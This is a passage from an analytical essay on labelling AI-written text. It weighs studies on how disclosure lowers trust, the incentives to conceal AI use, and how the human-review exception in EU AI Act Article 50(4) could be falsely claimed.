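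*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. Its short label for AI-edited articles is worded almost the same as the one in the eye-tracking study, so its detailed labels may also have mentioned human review. If so, mentioning human review did not prevent the loss of trust. With only 40 participants, the result is weak evidence either way.

A better test would show people the same text with no label, with "AI wrote this", or with "AI wrote this and Ruth checked it". It should also include the label "Ruth told the AI what to write but did not see the result", because agents increasingly work with advance approval and none of these experiments seems to have tested how recipients react to it.

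### When it pays to mislabel

If honest labels reduce trust and unlabelled AI text doesn't, senders have a reason to leave the label out. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust can encourage concealment and penalise people who follow disclosure rules. Most Linux contributors who used AI seem to have left out the kernel's `Assisted-by` tag, and at least one maintainer was removing it. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

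Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, so the choice between labeling and staying silent depends partly on the chance of exposure. Suppose an honest label lowers a client's trust in Ruth by 20%, as it did for the graphic designers, and exposure lowers it by 40%, a figure invented for this example. If there is a one-in-four chance that the client finds out, staying silent lowers trust by 10% on average, half as much as the label. Silence lowers trust more than the label, on average, only when the chance of exposure is above one in two.

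Exposure is probably less likely than for a short email. According to the University of Florida's account, employees can often detect AI-generated text, but Cardon and Coman told participants how much AI had helped, so their experiment can't show this. The LinkedIn study suggests that readers can't detect AI involvement unaided. Still, Ruth writes to the same clients for years, so the chance that one of them finds out grows with every email.

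In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article for a general audience, Schilke and Reimann (2025) suggest that fear of exposure could make people comply with a mandatory disclosure policy if organisations enforced it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. That could work for a rule that requires disclosure of all AI use. It works much less well for Article 50(4), because a detector can at best show that AI wrote a text. The publisher can admit that and reply that an editor reviewed it, and the code doesn't require the publisher to keep a record of the review.

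The exception does give honest publishers a good reason to review their text. If Ruth can check the shop-sign article in ten minutes, she can easily justify the time to legally avoid a label that might put off clients. At that pace, a website that publishes 500 AI-written articles a day would need about 83 hours of checking daily, or ten full-time employees. It would save a lot of money by having one employee press "approve" 500 times without reading the articles. The lenders whose staff signed thousands of unread affidavits faced much the same temptation.

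However, labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't always make it less persuasive. In the experiment described in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points, and that it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the labels.

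This matters because Article 50(4) covers this kind of writing. If Ruth mainly wants to change her neighbours' minds about shop signs, an honest label may do almost no harm. If she also wants the article to win clients, the 20% drop for graphic designers is more worrying. Schilke and Reimann also think the loss of trust may fade as AI use becomes more normal, so people would have less to gain from hiding it.

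A false claim of review is most likely to be discovered when the text contains a mistake that a careful reader would have caught. Ars Technica had to retract its article about the matplotlib dispute because the man it quoted knew he had never said those words. A publisher whose unread articles are mostly accurate could keep claiming the exception for years.
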